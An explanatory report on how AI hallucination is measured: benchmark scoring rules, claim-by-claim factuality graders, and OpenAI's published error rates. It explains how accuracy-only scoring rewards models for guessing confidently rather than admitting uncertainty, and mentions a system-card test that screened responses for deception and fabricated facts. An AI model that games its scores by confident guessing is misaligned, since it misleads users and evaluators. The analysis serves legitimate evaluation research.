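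Dropping easy questions lowers a model's score even if the model has not changed. If the testers removed 200 questions that Model A answers correctly, the model would have 370 correct and 370 wrong answers out of 800. Its accuracy would fall from 57 to 46 per cent and its net score from 20 to 0, while its hallucination rate would stay at 86 per cent. Artificial Analysis confirms that most models score lower on version 1.1. Easier questions are therefore unlikely to explain the rise in the best net score from 4.8 in November 2025 to 54, although the size of the rise on a fixed set of questions is unknown.

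The order of the developers has changed too. When the test began, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate more than three times the lowest. Google's models now have the two lowest rates, so a company's reputation for cautious or reckless models can go out of date within a year.

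### Why scoring only accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models are always like students taking an exam on which a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, so they lose nothing by guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Developers who train and select models to do well on such benchmarks will get models that guess.

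Kalai and colleagues also explain why a model produces false answers in the first place. In its initial training, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one it hasn't learned. The researchers derive a lower limit on the errors this causes. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the data contain no mistakes. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but scoring by accuracy gives developers no reason to do so. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

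A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. A model with probability *q* of being right can expect *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) points from answering. This is more than zero only if *q* is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*), so the model should abstain when its confidence is below that threshold. The net score of AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1, which puts the threshold at 50 per cent. Wei and colleagues give the example of a penalty of 9, which puts it at 90 per cent. None of the models they tested was right on 90 per cent of the questions it attempted.

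| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 57 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 38.5 | 35.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 25.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −276 | −133.2 |

*Scores per 100 questions for the two models in the worked example.*

Model A scores higher than Model B only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.7 points. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might use a penalty of 0.5, which would put Model A ahead with the same answers. No penalty is correct for every purpose, since a false answer does far more harm in a drug dosage than in a pub quiz.

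SimpleQA's F-score discourages guessing only a little. Wei and colleagues, who credit Kalai with noticing the problem, show that a model always gains by answering when it is more than 50 per cent sure. Their formula implies that it also gains from less certain guesses, as long as the chance of being right exceeds half its current F-score. For GPT-5, which scored 52.3 on SimpleQA Verified, that meant any guess with a better than 26 per cent chance of being right.

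The arithmetic behind the argument is sound, but it does not prove that scoring is the main reason models guess. In 2025 all the large developers competed on much the same benchmarks, yet on SimpleQA Verified Gemini 2.5 Pro left 1 per cent of the questions unanswered and Claude Opus 4 left 65 per cent. Developers therefore still have a good deal of choice over how often their models decline to answer, despite the incentive.

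Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising abstention, because they expect a few specialised tests to have little influence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench. SWE-bench tests programming, where the case for penalising failed attempts is weaker. Artificial Analysis argues that a failed attempt can be useful in programming, whereas an invented fact never is.

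The company has since built a reward for abstention into its main ranking. According to its methodology, AA-Omniscience makes up 15 per cent of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with 10 per cent for accuracy and 5 per cent for a low hallucination rate. For Model B, a guess raises the index only if it is at least 57 or 58 per cent likely to be right. If Model A turned one of its abstentions into a correct answer, it would gain 0.01 points for accuracy but lose 0.01 because its hallucination rate would rise, leaving its index score unchanged.

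### The objections about web search and hedging

An OpenAI employee defended GPT-5.5's hallucination rate in an online discussion. The employee's main objections to the AA-Omniscience test were that it runs without web search, which OpenAI trains its models to use, and that it gives no credit for a hedged answer such as "I think it's X, but I'm not sure."

When Haas and colleagues let models use tools on SimpleQA Verified, the results were nearly perfect, so GPT-5's 44 per cent rate of false answers does not show how often it would be wrong with a search engine. But every SimpleQA question comes with web pages that contain the answer, and Haas and colleagues had dropped questions on which sources disagreed, so search will help less when the answer is obscure or disputed.

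A model with a search tool also has to search when it needs to and use the right search terms. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a way of connecting models to other software. A model that can't expand the acronym correctly may search for the wrong thing. Search also introduces the risk that the model will misreport the pages it finds.

The objection about hedging is partly right. In one of the grader's examples for AA-Omniscience, a model is asked who first proposed a thought experiment in philosophy. It replies that it doesn't know but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reference answer is Ginet, but the response counts as not attempted. A model can therefore admit ignorance and still suggest possible answers without losing points, though it gains none for including the right name. Requests for more context also count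 as not attempted, so they lose no points either.

Hedging an answer makes no difference to its grade under SimpleQA Verified's rules. If "James" is wrong, "It may be James, but I'm not sure" is also marked wrong, and a hesitant correct answer earns as much as a confident one. AA-Omniscience discourages such hedges by asking for the answer alone, without explanation. This is a loss for the user, since a warning that an answer may be wrong is useful. But GPT-5.5 could say that it didn't know, and the instructions recommended this. They did not state the size of the penalty, however, so a model that was 40 per cent sure could not determine from them that it should abstain.

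A fairer test could ask the model to state its confidence in each answer, and score both the answer and the confidence. One way to do this is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a wrong answer scores 0.81 if given with 90 per cent confidence but 0.09 if given with 30 per cent. On average, a model does best by stating its real chance of being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with this score alongside a reward for correct answers improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and accuracy.

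Whether credit for hedging would have helped GPT-5.5 depends on whether it hedges its wrong answers more than its right ones. If Model A attached "I'm not sure" to all 940 of its answers, the phrase would not help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. Wei and colleagues asked each of OpenAI's 2024 models to state its confidence as a percentage with each SimpleQA answer. Answers with higher percentages were correct more often, but the percentages were consistently higher than the models' actual accuracy.

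## Checking long answers claim by claim against outside evidence

A biography has no single reference answer, and it usually mixes true and false statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted about 35 claims in the average biography by ChatGPT, and 40 per cent of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The grader therefore has to judge each claim separately, and it also has to find the evidence, usually in an encyclopedia or on the web. OpenAI's web-enabled grader for chatbot conversations works the same way.

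### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose a chatbot writes: "The Golden Gate Bridge is a breathtaking sight. It opened in 1937 and had the longest main span of any suspension bridge until 1981. Joseph Strauss was its chief engineer."

The first step is to split the paragraph into four claims, two of which come from the second sentence. The next step is to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, here by replacing "it" and "its" with the name of the bridge. The grader drops the first claim because it is an opinion, then searches for evidence on each of the others and gives each a verdict.

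| Claim after rewriting | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge is a breathtaking sight. | None needed | Dropped |
| The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. | Histories of the bridge give 1937. | Supported |
| The Golden Gate Bridge had the longest main span of any suspension bridge until 1981. | The Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge in New York took the record in 1964. | Contradicted |
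| Joseph Strauss was the chief engineer of the Golden Gate Bridge. | Histories of the bridge name Strauss. | Supported |

The last step is to combine the verdicts. Two of the three checked claims are supported, so the paragraph scores 67 per cent. If the grader had kept the opinion and marked it unsupported, the score would be 50 per cent. If it had instead split the claim about the span into a true claim, "once had the longest main span", and a false one, "lost the record in 1981", the score would be 75 per cent.

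### FActScore and its human annotators

FActScore was the first widely used version of this procedure. Min and colleagues asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Only PerplexityAI searched the web. InstructGPT split the biographies into claims and human annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then compared each claim with the English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant to the request. Two people labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88 to 96 per cent of the claims, depending on the system.

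A system's score is the average share of claims in its biographies that are supported, leaving out requests it declined. InstructGPT scored 42.5 per cent, ChatGPT 58.3 and PerplexityAI 71.5. ChatGPT's score fell from 80 per cent for the people mentioned most often in training data to 16 per cent for those mentioned least, and all three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography.

These scores count irrelevant claims as failures. Leaving them out would raise ChatGPT's score to about 65 per cent and PerplexityAI's to about 85, calculated from the published shares. PerplexityAI scored 71.5 per cent, but it often copied irrelevant search results, so many of the remaining 28.5 per cent of its claims failed because they were irrelevant, not because they were found to be false.

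Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic graders. The simplest prompts a language model to label a claim true or false. Others include relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt, and some add a second test based on how probable the claim's words are.

| Grader | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
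| ChatGPT, no evidence | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT, Wikipedia passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA 7B, Wikipedia passages | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| LLaMA 7B, passages and second test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |

*Percentage of supported claims in each system's biographies, according to each grader.*

When ChatGPT checked claims without evidence, it marked most of those written by InstructGPT and ChatGPT as correct, and PerplexityAI fell from first place to last. Giving the checking models Wikipedia passages brought their scores much closer to the human ones, although ChatGPT still scored higher than PerplexityAI when LLaMA did the checking.

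Min and colleagues report an error of less than 2 percentage points, but they get this by picking the best grader for each system, and no single grader came that close on all three. The error is the difference between two averages, so wrongly accepted claims and wrongly rejected ones cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than LLaMA, yet LLaMA with the second test came closer to the human averages for two of the three systems because its mistakes were more evenly balanced.

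### SAFE, LongFact and the first challenge to them

In 2024, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search so that the method could cover other subjects. It was released with LongFact, a set of prompts asking for long answers about particular objects or concepts. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, which cover 38 topics. SAFE uses FActScore's instructions to split an answer into claims, then rewrites vague claims, removes irrelevant ones and searches for evidence on the rest.

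Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out in *VERISCORE* that SAFE's verdicts were compared with those of human annotators only on the FActScore biographies. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe the agreement as strong, but it is little evidence of how well SAFE checks answers to LongFact's prompts.

Song and colleagues' own method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that outside evidence could confirm, and keeps details such as time and place attached to them. Three annotators compared its lists of claims with SAFE's for a range of texts and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. But they were asked to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce.

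Annotators then checked 320 of VeriScore's claims against Google results. The evidence supported 55 per cent of them and contradicted 3 per cent. For the other 42 per cent it was inconclusive, mostly because the results didn't mention some part of the claim. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a low score may reflect false answers or poor search results. One claim it marked unsupported was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. Song and colleagues searched at length and found nothing for or against it.

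### Precision, recall and F1@K

FActScore measures factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported. A model can score well by saying very little. Min and colleagues found that two small models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both had a precision of about 40 per cent, although Vicuna's biographies contained 46 claims on average and Alpaca's only 17.

SAFE and VeriScore therefore also reward an answer for the amount of supported information in it. They set a target, *K*, for the number of supported claims an answer should contain. If *S* of an answer's *N* claims are supported, then:

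- precision: *P* = *S* / *N*
- recall: *R* = the smaller of *S* / *K* and 1
- F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* is 0

If an answer has 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims, and *K* is 64, precision is 40/50, or 0.80, and recall is 40/64, or 0.625. F1@K is then 2 × 0.80 × 0.625 / 1.425, or about 0.70.

| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
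| One safe sentence | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| The answer above | 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.70 |
| A longer answer | 64 | 36 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The longer answer scores highest even though it contains more than three times as many unsupported claims as the answer above. Until an answer reaches *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (*N* + *K*), so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the chance that it is supported exceeds half the current score. For the answer above, that threshold is 35 per cent. SimpleQA's F-score rewards guessing in the same way. Once the answer has reached *K*, a new claim helps only if its chance of being supported exceeds the share of existing claims that are supported.

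Song and colleagues observed this effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The November 2023 version averaged 43.5 out of 100, compared with 56.0 for the June version. They attribute the drop to shorter answers, which averaged about 9 sentences instead of 16.

The choice of *K* matters as much as the formula. With *K* at 32 instead of 64, the answer with 40 supported claims would score 0.89. Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims across all the models' answers to the same type of prompt, which gave 32 for LongFact and 11 for everyday chatbot conversations. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, a more lenient target. Under either rule, adding long-winded models to the test can raise *K* and lower the scores of models whose answers haven't changed.

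### Where the steps fail

Splitting a sentence can remove a qualification that made it true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Splitting this as finely as possible may produce the claim "France has a population of 64.5 million", which a page that includes the overseas departments will appear to contradict. But if the sentence is kept whole, a wrong year makes the entire claim unsupported even if the population figure is right. TriQua keeps the details attached but scores each one separately, so the sentence with a wrong year would get two points out of three.

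An extracted claim can also look complete while missing context it needs. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence reporting that John Smith, on a podcast about electric vehicles, supports government regulations. The extracted claim, "John Smith supports government regulations", leaves out electric vehicles. A search might then show that he opposes regulating AI or healthcare, and the grader would reject an accurate report of the podcast.

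Trivial claims inflate the score. SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" from one text and "Longwood House is a place" from a description of Napoleon's last home. From the same description, it also extracted three overlapping claims that the house is a museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. Adding "the Golden Gate Bridge is a bridge" and "Joseph Strauss was a person" to the three claims in the bridge example would raise the score from 67 to 80 per cent.

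The evidence itself may be wrong. PerplexityAI wrote that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for new directors. A table on Wikipedia lists one such award, but a sentence there says he won several and cites a news article that doesn't support this. A grader who retrieved only that sentence would mark the false claim as supported. Min and colleagues designed FActScore on the assumption that its source never contradicts itself, and they chose Wikipedia partly because it seldom does.

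Old evidence can make a true claim look false. The 2023 article that led Copilot to say NATO had 30 members would also lead a grader to reject the current number, 32. Stating a date in the claim helps only if the grader also checks the date of the evidence.

Finally, a grader can approve every claim in an answer and still miss an unsupported connection between claims or an omission. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Evidence that he won and that he had this reputation doesn't show that the win strengthened it. For omissions, Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England. It says that she was queen, that her father's annulment led to her exclusion from the succession, and that her half-brother became king instead,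 but it doesn't explain how she came to the throne.

### Better claims and fewer searches

Most of the methods published since 2024 try to extract better claims or to check them with less work. Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, removes content that nobody can check, looks for ambiguity, and then splits the sentence into claims. For example, a sentence might credit AI with advances in clean energy and greener farming at two companies. It could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies, or one field at each. If the surrounding text doesn't show which is meant, Claimify discards the sentence. This avoids verdicts on claims the answer never made, but any errors in the sentence go unchecked.

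Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other methods on 396 answers by Microsoft Copilot. One of those methods, DnD, splits and rewrites sentences in a single step. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract claims for every method and to judge the results, and they checked samples of its judgements by hand.

| Method | Claims | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable details covered | Uncheckable details left out |
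|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore's claims were accurate but missed almost half of the details a grader could have checked. SAFE and DnD covered far more of those details, but they also included most of the material that no grader could check. About one in ten of DnD's claims did not follow from the answer, so a grader could mark a model down for something that was not in its answer.

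Metropolitansky and Larson also tested whether the claims had lost important context. They checked each claim as extracted, then again with as much context as possible. With evidence from Google, the added context changed the verdict on 11.5 per cent of Claimify's claims and between 11.9 and 13.0 per cent of the other methods' claims. Some claims gained support and others lost it, so much of the effect cancels out in the average score.

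Reading the claims may not reveal it either. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. They found one that misstated the answer and 13, or 3 per cent, that could not be understood on their own. The study used different texts, but the claim about John Smith's views on regulation would also have passed this test.

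Cost is the other main concern. Song and colleagues spent $1,038, or about $2.60 an answer, using commercial models to check 400 answers written by GPT-4o. They then trained free models to do the work. VeriFastScore (2025), a faster successor, searches for evidence on each sentence, then uses one trained model to extract and check the claims together. FaStFact, also from 2025, reduces the number of searches by relying on what the model already knows.

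*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) returns to checking whole sentences. It maps which people, places and things a sentence connects. It checks simple sentences directly and breaks up only the complicated ones, searching again for evidence on any part that remains uncertain.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *EAVer* that older methods kept retrieving the same pages for related claims. They trained a small model to group claims about the same subject, search only when its confidence is low, and reuse its notes on what it finds. The model makes about 3 searches per answer, compared with 107 for SAFE.

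| Method | Units checked per answer | Model calls | Searches (Wang and colleagues) | Searches (Zheng and colleagues) | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94 | 125 | 94 | 107 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 34 | 45 | 34 | 19 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 28 | 57 | 20 | 16 | 36% |
| FaStFact | 17 | 23 | 5 | – | – |
| ElementCheck | 18 | 26 | 21 | – | – |
| EAVer | – | – | – | 3 | 36% |

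*The units are claims, except for ElementCheck, where they are sentences. FaStFact's figure counts requests for web pages. The last column gives the share of claims labelled unsupported by human annotators that each method marked as supported, as measured by Zheng and colleagues.*

SAFE made the most searches but missed the largest share of unsupported claims. EAVer and VeriFastScore missed the same share as each other, but EAVer was better at recognising supported and unsupported claims taken together. Even these two missed more than a third of the unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8, without any search, missed 42 per cent, fewer than SAFE or VeriScore. The methods don't all use the same underlying model, so this doesn't show that search is useless.

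### How far the scores move

On simple biographies, how a grader splits the text into claims makes little difference to the score. Liu and colleagues compared TriQua, VeriScore and RefChecker on 157 ChatGPT biographies, using the same Wikipedia articles and language model for each method. RefChecker reduces each claim to a subject, a relation and an object. With the largest Qwen3.5 model, each method's scores differed from the human scores by 8 to 9 percentage points on average, and their correlation with the human scores was between 0.88 and 0.89. Replacing that model with GPT-OSS-120B raised RefChecker's average error from 8.5 to 10.1 points, a bigger change than any switch between splitting methods made with Qwen.

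The checking step has a larger effect. *MedScore* (2025) reports that the choice of verification method greatly changes the score for medical answers. Wang and colleagues varied how much evidence GPT-4o-mini was given and tested whether searching again for the uncertain parts of a sentence helped.

| Evidence | Unsupported sentences caught, one search | Unsupported sentences caught, with a second search |
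|---|---|---|
| 10 search snippets | 16% | 52% |
| 20 search snippets | 11% | 43% |
| Passages from 5 full web pages | 9% | 41% |

Adding evidence made the grader worse at catching unsupported sentences. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because the extra text contained more irrelevant material. A second, more specific search helped far more than a larger first search.

A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the share of sentences rated as supported could range from 66 to 92 per cent for the same answers, depending on the set-up. According to the human labels, the share was about 81 per cent. With 10 snippets and one search, GPT-4o-mini would give 92 per cent. With a second search it would give 81 per cent, matching the human figure only because its errors cancelled out. It still accepted almost half of the unsupported sentences and rejected a similar number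 of supported ones. With the same evidence and a second search, GPT-5.1 would give about 66 per cent, because it rejected 71 per cent of the unsupported sentences but also a quarter of the supported ones.

Rankings also depend on what the models write about. In Song and colleagues' tests, Claude 3 Haiku beat the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on LongFact, by 79.4 to 77.6, but lost to it on biographies, by 37.1 to 45.9. Both models did far worse on the biographies, perhaps because FActScore's prompts are mainly about lesser-known people and LongFact's are about popular topics, as Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) suggest in *IUQ*. They also found that models contradict themselves more often when writing biographies.

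## Error rates measured on chatbot conversations

SimpleQA and LongFact consist of questions written for a test, so they can't show how often ChatGPT is wrong about the things people ask it. OpenAI therefore also tests its models on prompts from real conversations and publishes the results in system cards, the documents on testing and risk that accompany its new models. The error rates vary widely, even for a single model, depending on which prompts OpenAI chose and what it counted as an error.

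### How OpenAI measured GPT-5

For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI tested models on prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT conversations and let the models browse the web. A language model with web access extracted the factual claims from each response, checked them and classed the errors as major or minor. Human checkers agreed with this grader on 75 per cent of claims.

OpenAI reported two error rates. The claim-level rate is the share of claims with any error, major or minor. The response-level rate is the share of responses with at least one major error.

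| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

*Results that OpenAI published in August 2025 for ordinary ChatGPT prompts, with browsing on.*

Like its predecessor o3, gpt-5-thinking reasons at length before it answers. The faster gpt-5-main succeeded GPT-4o.

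The last column matters because a model can make fewer errors by saying less. Saying less explains little of gpt-5-thinking's advantage over o3, since the two made nearly the same number of correct claims per response. But gpt-5-main made about one fewer correct claim per response than GPT-4o, which may account for part of its lower response-level error rate.

The test counts only factual errors, so a true claim passes even if ChatGPT cites a page that doesn't contain it. The grader also searches the same web as the model, so both may rely on the same inaccurate page.

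### The same model on other prompts

OpenAI also tested gpt-5-thinking on prompts from LongFact and FActScore, this time with o3 as the grader. One instance of o3 listed the claims in a response that were relevant to the prompt. Other instances then browsed the web to check them in batches of ten, and marked each claim true, false or unsure. These instances also received the prompt and the whole response, which should reduce the risk of misjudging a claim taken out of context.

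| Prompts | Browsing on | Browsing off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT conversations | 4.5% of claims | – |
| LongFact, questions about concepts | 0.7% of claims | 1.1% of claims |
| LongFact, questions about objects | 0.8% of claims | 1.4% of claims |
| FActScore, biographies | 1.0% of claims | 3.7% of claims |
| SimpleQA | – | 40% of answers |

*Error rates for gpt-5-thinking. The LongFact and FActScore figures come from OpenAI's chart for browsing on and its chart for browsing off.*

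With browsing on, the claim-level error rate for ordinary conversations was more than four times the rate for any of the public prompt sets. One likely reason is that LongFact and FActScore cover subjects that are easy to look up, whereas users also ask about obscure or disputed matters. Differences in grading may also explain some of the gap. SimpleQA's 40 per cent is so high because OpenAI selected questions that its earlier models had answered wrongly.

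Turning browsing off raised the error rate by more than half for LongFact's questions about concepts and nearly quadrupled it for biographies. Biographies contain many dates and names that a model may not have learned but can look up. ChatGPT browses by default, but OpenAI notes that many requests through its API, which lets other software use its models, do not use browsing. A user of such software may therefore see more errors than were measured with browsing on.

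### From claims to responses

An error rate of 1 per cent per claim sounds low, but most responses contain several claims. If each of *n* claims has a probability *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability that a response contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For eight claims with a 1 per cent error rate, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>8</sup>, or about 7.7 per cent.

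| Error rate per claim | 8 claims | 20 claims | 35 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 18.2% | 29.7% |
| 4.5% | 30.8% | 60.2% | 80.0% |

*Share of responses with at least one error, if errors are independent. Thirty-five claims is about the length of the ChatGPT biographies in the FActScore study.*

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because one mistake often leads to another. A model that dates the opening of the Golden Gate Bridge to 1927 will probably get the bridge's age and fiftieth anniversary wrong too. A model that knows little about a subject may also make several unrelated mistakes in one response.

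Suppose 100 responses contain eight claims each and 1 per cent of the claims, or eight in all, are wrong. The share of responses containing an error is 1 per cent if all eight wrong claims are in the same response, and 8 per cent if each is in a different one. The 7.7 per cent from the formula is close to this maximum, so the true share is probably lower.

For gpt-5-thinking, 7.2 correct claims per response and a 4.5 per cent error rate imply about 7.5 claims per response. That is about 34 wrong claims per 100 responses. If the errors were independent, about 29 per cent of responses would contain at least one. OpenAI's figure of 4.8 per cent is much lower because it leaves out responses with only minor errors, and perhaps also because errors cluster. The published figures don't show how much each contributes. But a reader who takes 4.8 per cent as the share of responses with any error could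 understate that share by a factor of six.

### Why GPT-5's rate changed from 4.5 to 1.1 per cent

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) introduced GPT-5.2 and again reported errors by claim and by response. The news site Aigazine gave the figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking and its two predecessors.

| Model | Source of the figures | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
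|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 card | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.2 card | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 card | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 card | 0.8% | 5.8% |

*GPT-5 Thinking is the model that the first card calls gpt-5-thinking. The figures from the GPT-5.2 card are as reported by Aigazine.*

Between the two cards, GPT-5's claim-level rate fell by three quarters while its response-level rate rose by half. OpenAI does not explain either change. It says that figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those at launch, but an improved version of GPT-5 would be unlikely to make major errors in more of its responses.

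The size of the new rates suggests that OpenAI changed how it measured errors. If responses still contained about 7.5 claims on average, a rate of 1.1 per cent would mean about eight wrong claims per 100 responses. Since about seven of those responses contained a major error, nearly every wrong claim would have to be major and in a different response. In the first card, there were 34 wrong claims per 100 responses, but only about five responses contained a major error.

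One possible explanation is that the grader extracted more claims from each response. With 30 claims per response instead of 7.5, a rate of 1.1 per cent would give 33 wrong claims per 100 responses, almost the same as before. The grader may have split sentences more finely or counted more trivial claims, or the responses may have become longer. OpenAI may also have stopped counting most minor errors. The first card defines the claim-level rate as covering "minor or major errors", but the second refers only to claims with "a factual error". The conversations may have been different too.

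By the second card's own figures, the claim-level error rate fell by about 27 per cent and the response-level rate by 21 per cent. The fall from 4.5 per cent for GPT-5 to 0.8 per cent for GPT-5.2 therefore does not show that errors became 82 per cent rarer. The smaller reductions fit OpenAI's description of GPT-5.2 as on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

The size of a reported improvement also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. OpenAI reported on its launch page for GPT-5.2 that responses with errors were 30 per cent less common than with GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5 on both measures in the card, so part of that improvement only reversed the earlier decline.

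Without browsing, GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a commentary on that model's release, cites a Mashable report that gave hallucination rates of 16.8 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7 for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These are probably shares of responses, because if they were shares of claims, turning browsing off would have increased GPT-5.2's errors more than thirteenfold, far more than the increases for GPT-5 on the public prompts.

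### Conversations chosen because they are difficult

OpenAI's 2026 results put more weight on prompts that are likely to produce errors. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for updated versions of the GPT-5.6 models, described three sets:

- conversations that ask for a lot of factual information
- conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error
- difficult questions about medicine, law and finance, where errors could do serious harm

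OpenAI warns that the error rates on these sets do not represent ordinary use. Suppose 10 per cent of ChatGPT's conversations are mainly about facts and 20 per cent of the responses in them contain an error, compared with 1 per cent of responses in other conversations. The overall rate would then be 2.9 per cent, but a test on the factual conversations alone would give 20 per cent.

The high-stakes set also differs from an earlier test on similar subjects, reported in the GPT-5.2 card. For that test, OpenAI used a classifier to select ordinary conversations in five fields, including finance and tax, and law and regulation. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking's error rate was below 1 per cent in every field, but that result is weak evidence about error rates on the difficult legal and financial questions in the newer set.

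Conversations flagged by users can also make a new model look better than it is. For example, an old and a new model might each make errors in 100 of the same 1,000 conversations, but mostly in different ones. If users flag the old model's 100 errors and OpenAI tests both models on those conversations, the old model may make errors in nearly all of them again. The new model may make errors in only about 10, although it is no more accurate overall. The bias is smaller if errors vary from one attempt to the next, or if the flagged conversations come from several older models.

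Users can flag only the errors they notice, so a plausible false date in an answer about an unfamiliar subject may never be flagged. Some users will also flag claims that are true.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) measures whether the new response in each flagged conversation contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but was much less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The two results could differ this way if the model often avoids the original error but makes a different one.

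The same card includes a test on more typical conversations. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow it to use their data, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final response to each. Another model then checked the responses for several kinds of deceptive behaviour, including fabricated facts. OpenAI describes the rate of fabrication as very low but cautions that the judging model was not very precise. Because the test looks for deception, it probably misses most unintentional errors, such as an incorrectly recalled date.

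### Percentage reductions

The headline results from 2026 are mostly comparisons with an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no section on factual errors among its baseline safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model for everyday use, in May. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares it mainly with GPT-5.3 Instant because there was no GPT-5.4 Instant. Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* reported the reductions in the table's first two rows.

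| Date | New model | Compared with | Prompts | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes | 52.5% fewer false claims |
| May | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Flagged by users | 37.3% fewer false claims |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Flagged by users | Slightly fewer |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol, updated | GPT-5.5 Instant | All three sets | About 60% fewer |
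| August | GPT-5.6 Luna, updated | GPT-5.5 Instant | High-stakes | Over 60% fewer |
| August | GPT-5.6 Luna, updated | GPT-5.5 Instant | The other two sets | About 30% fewer |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagged by users | Substantially fewer |

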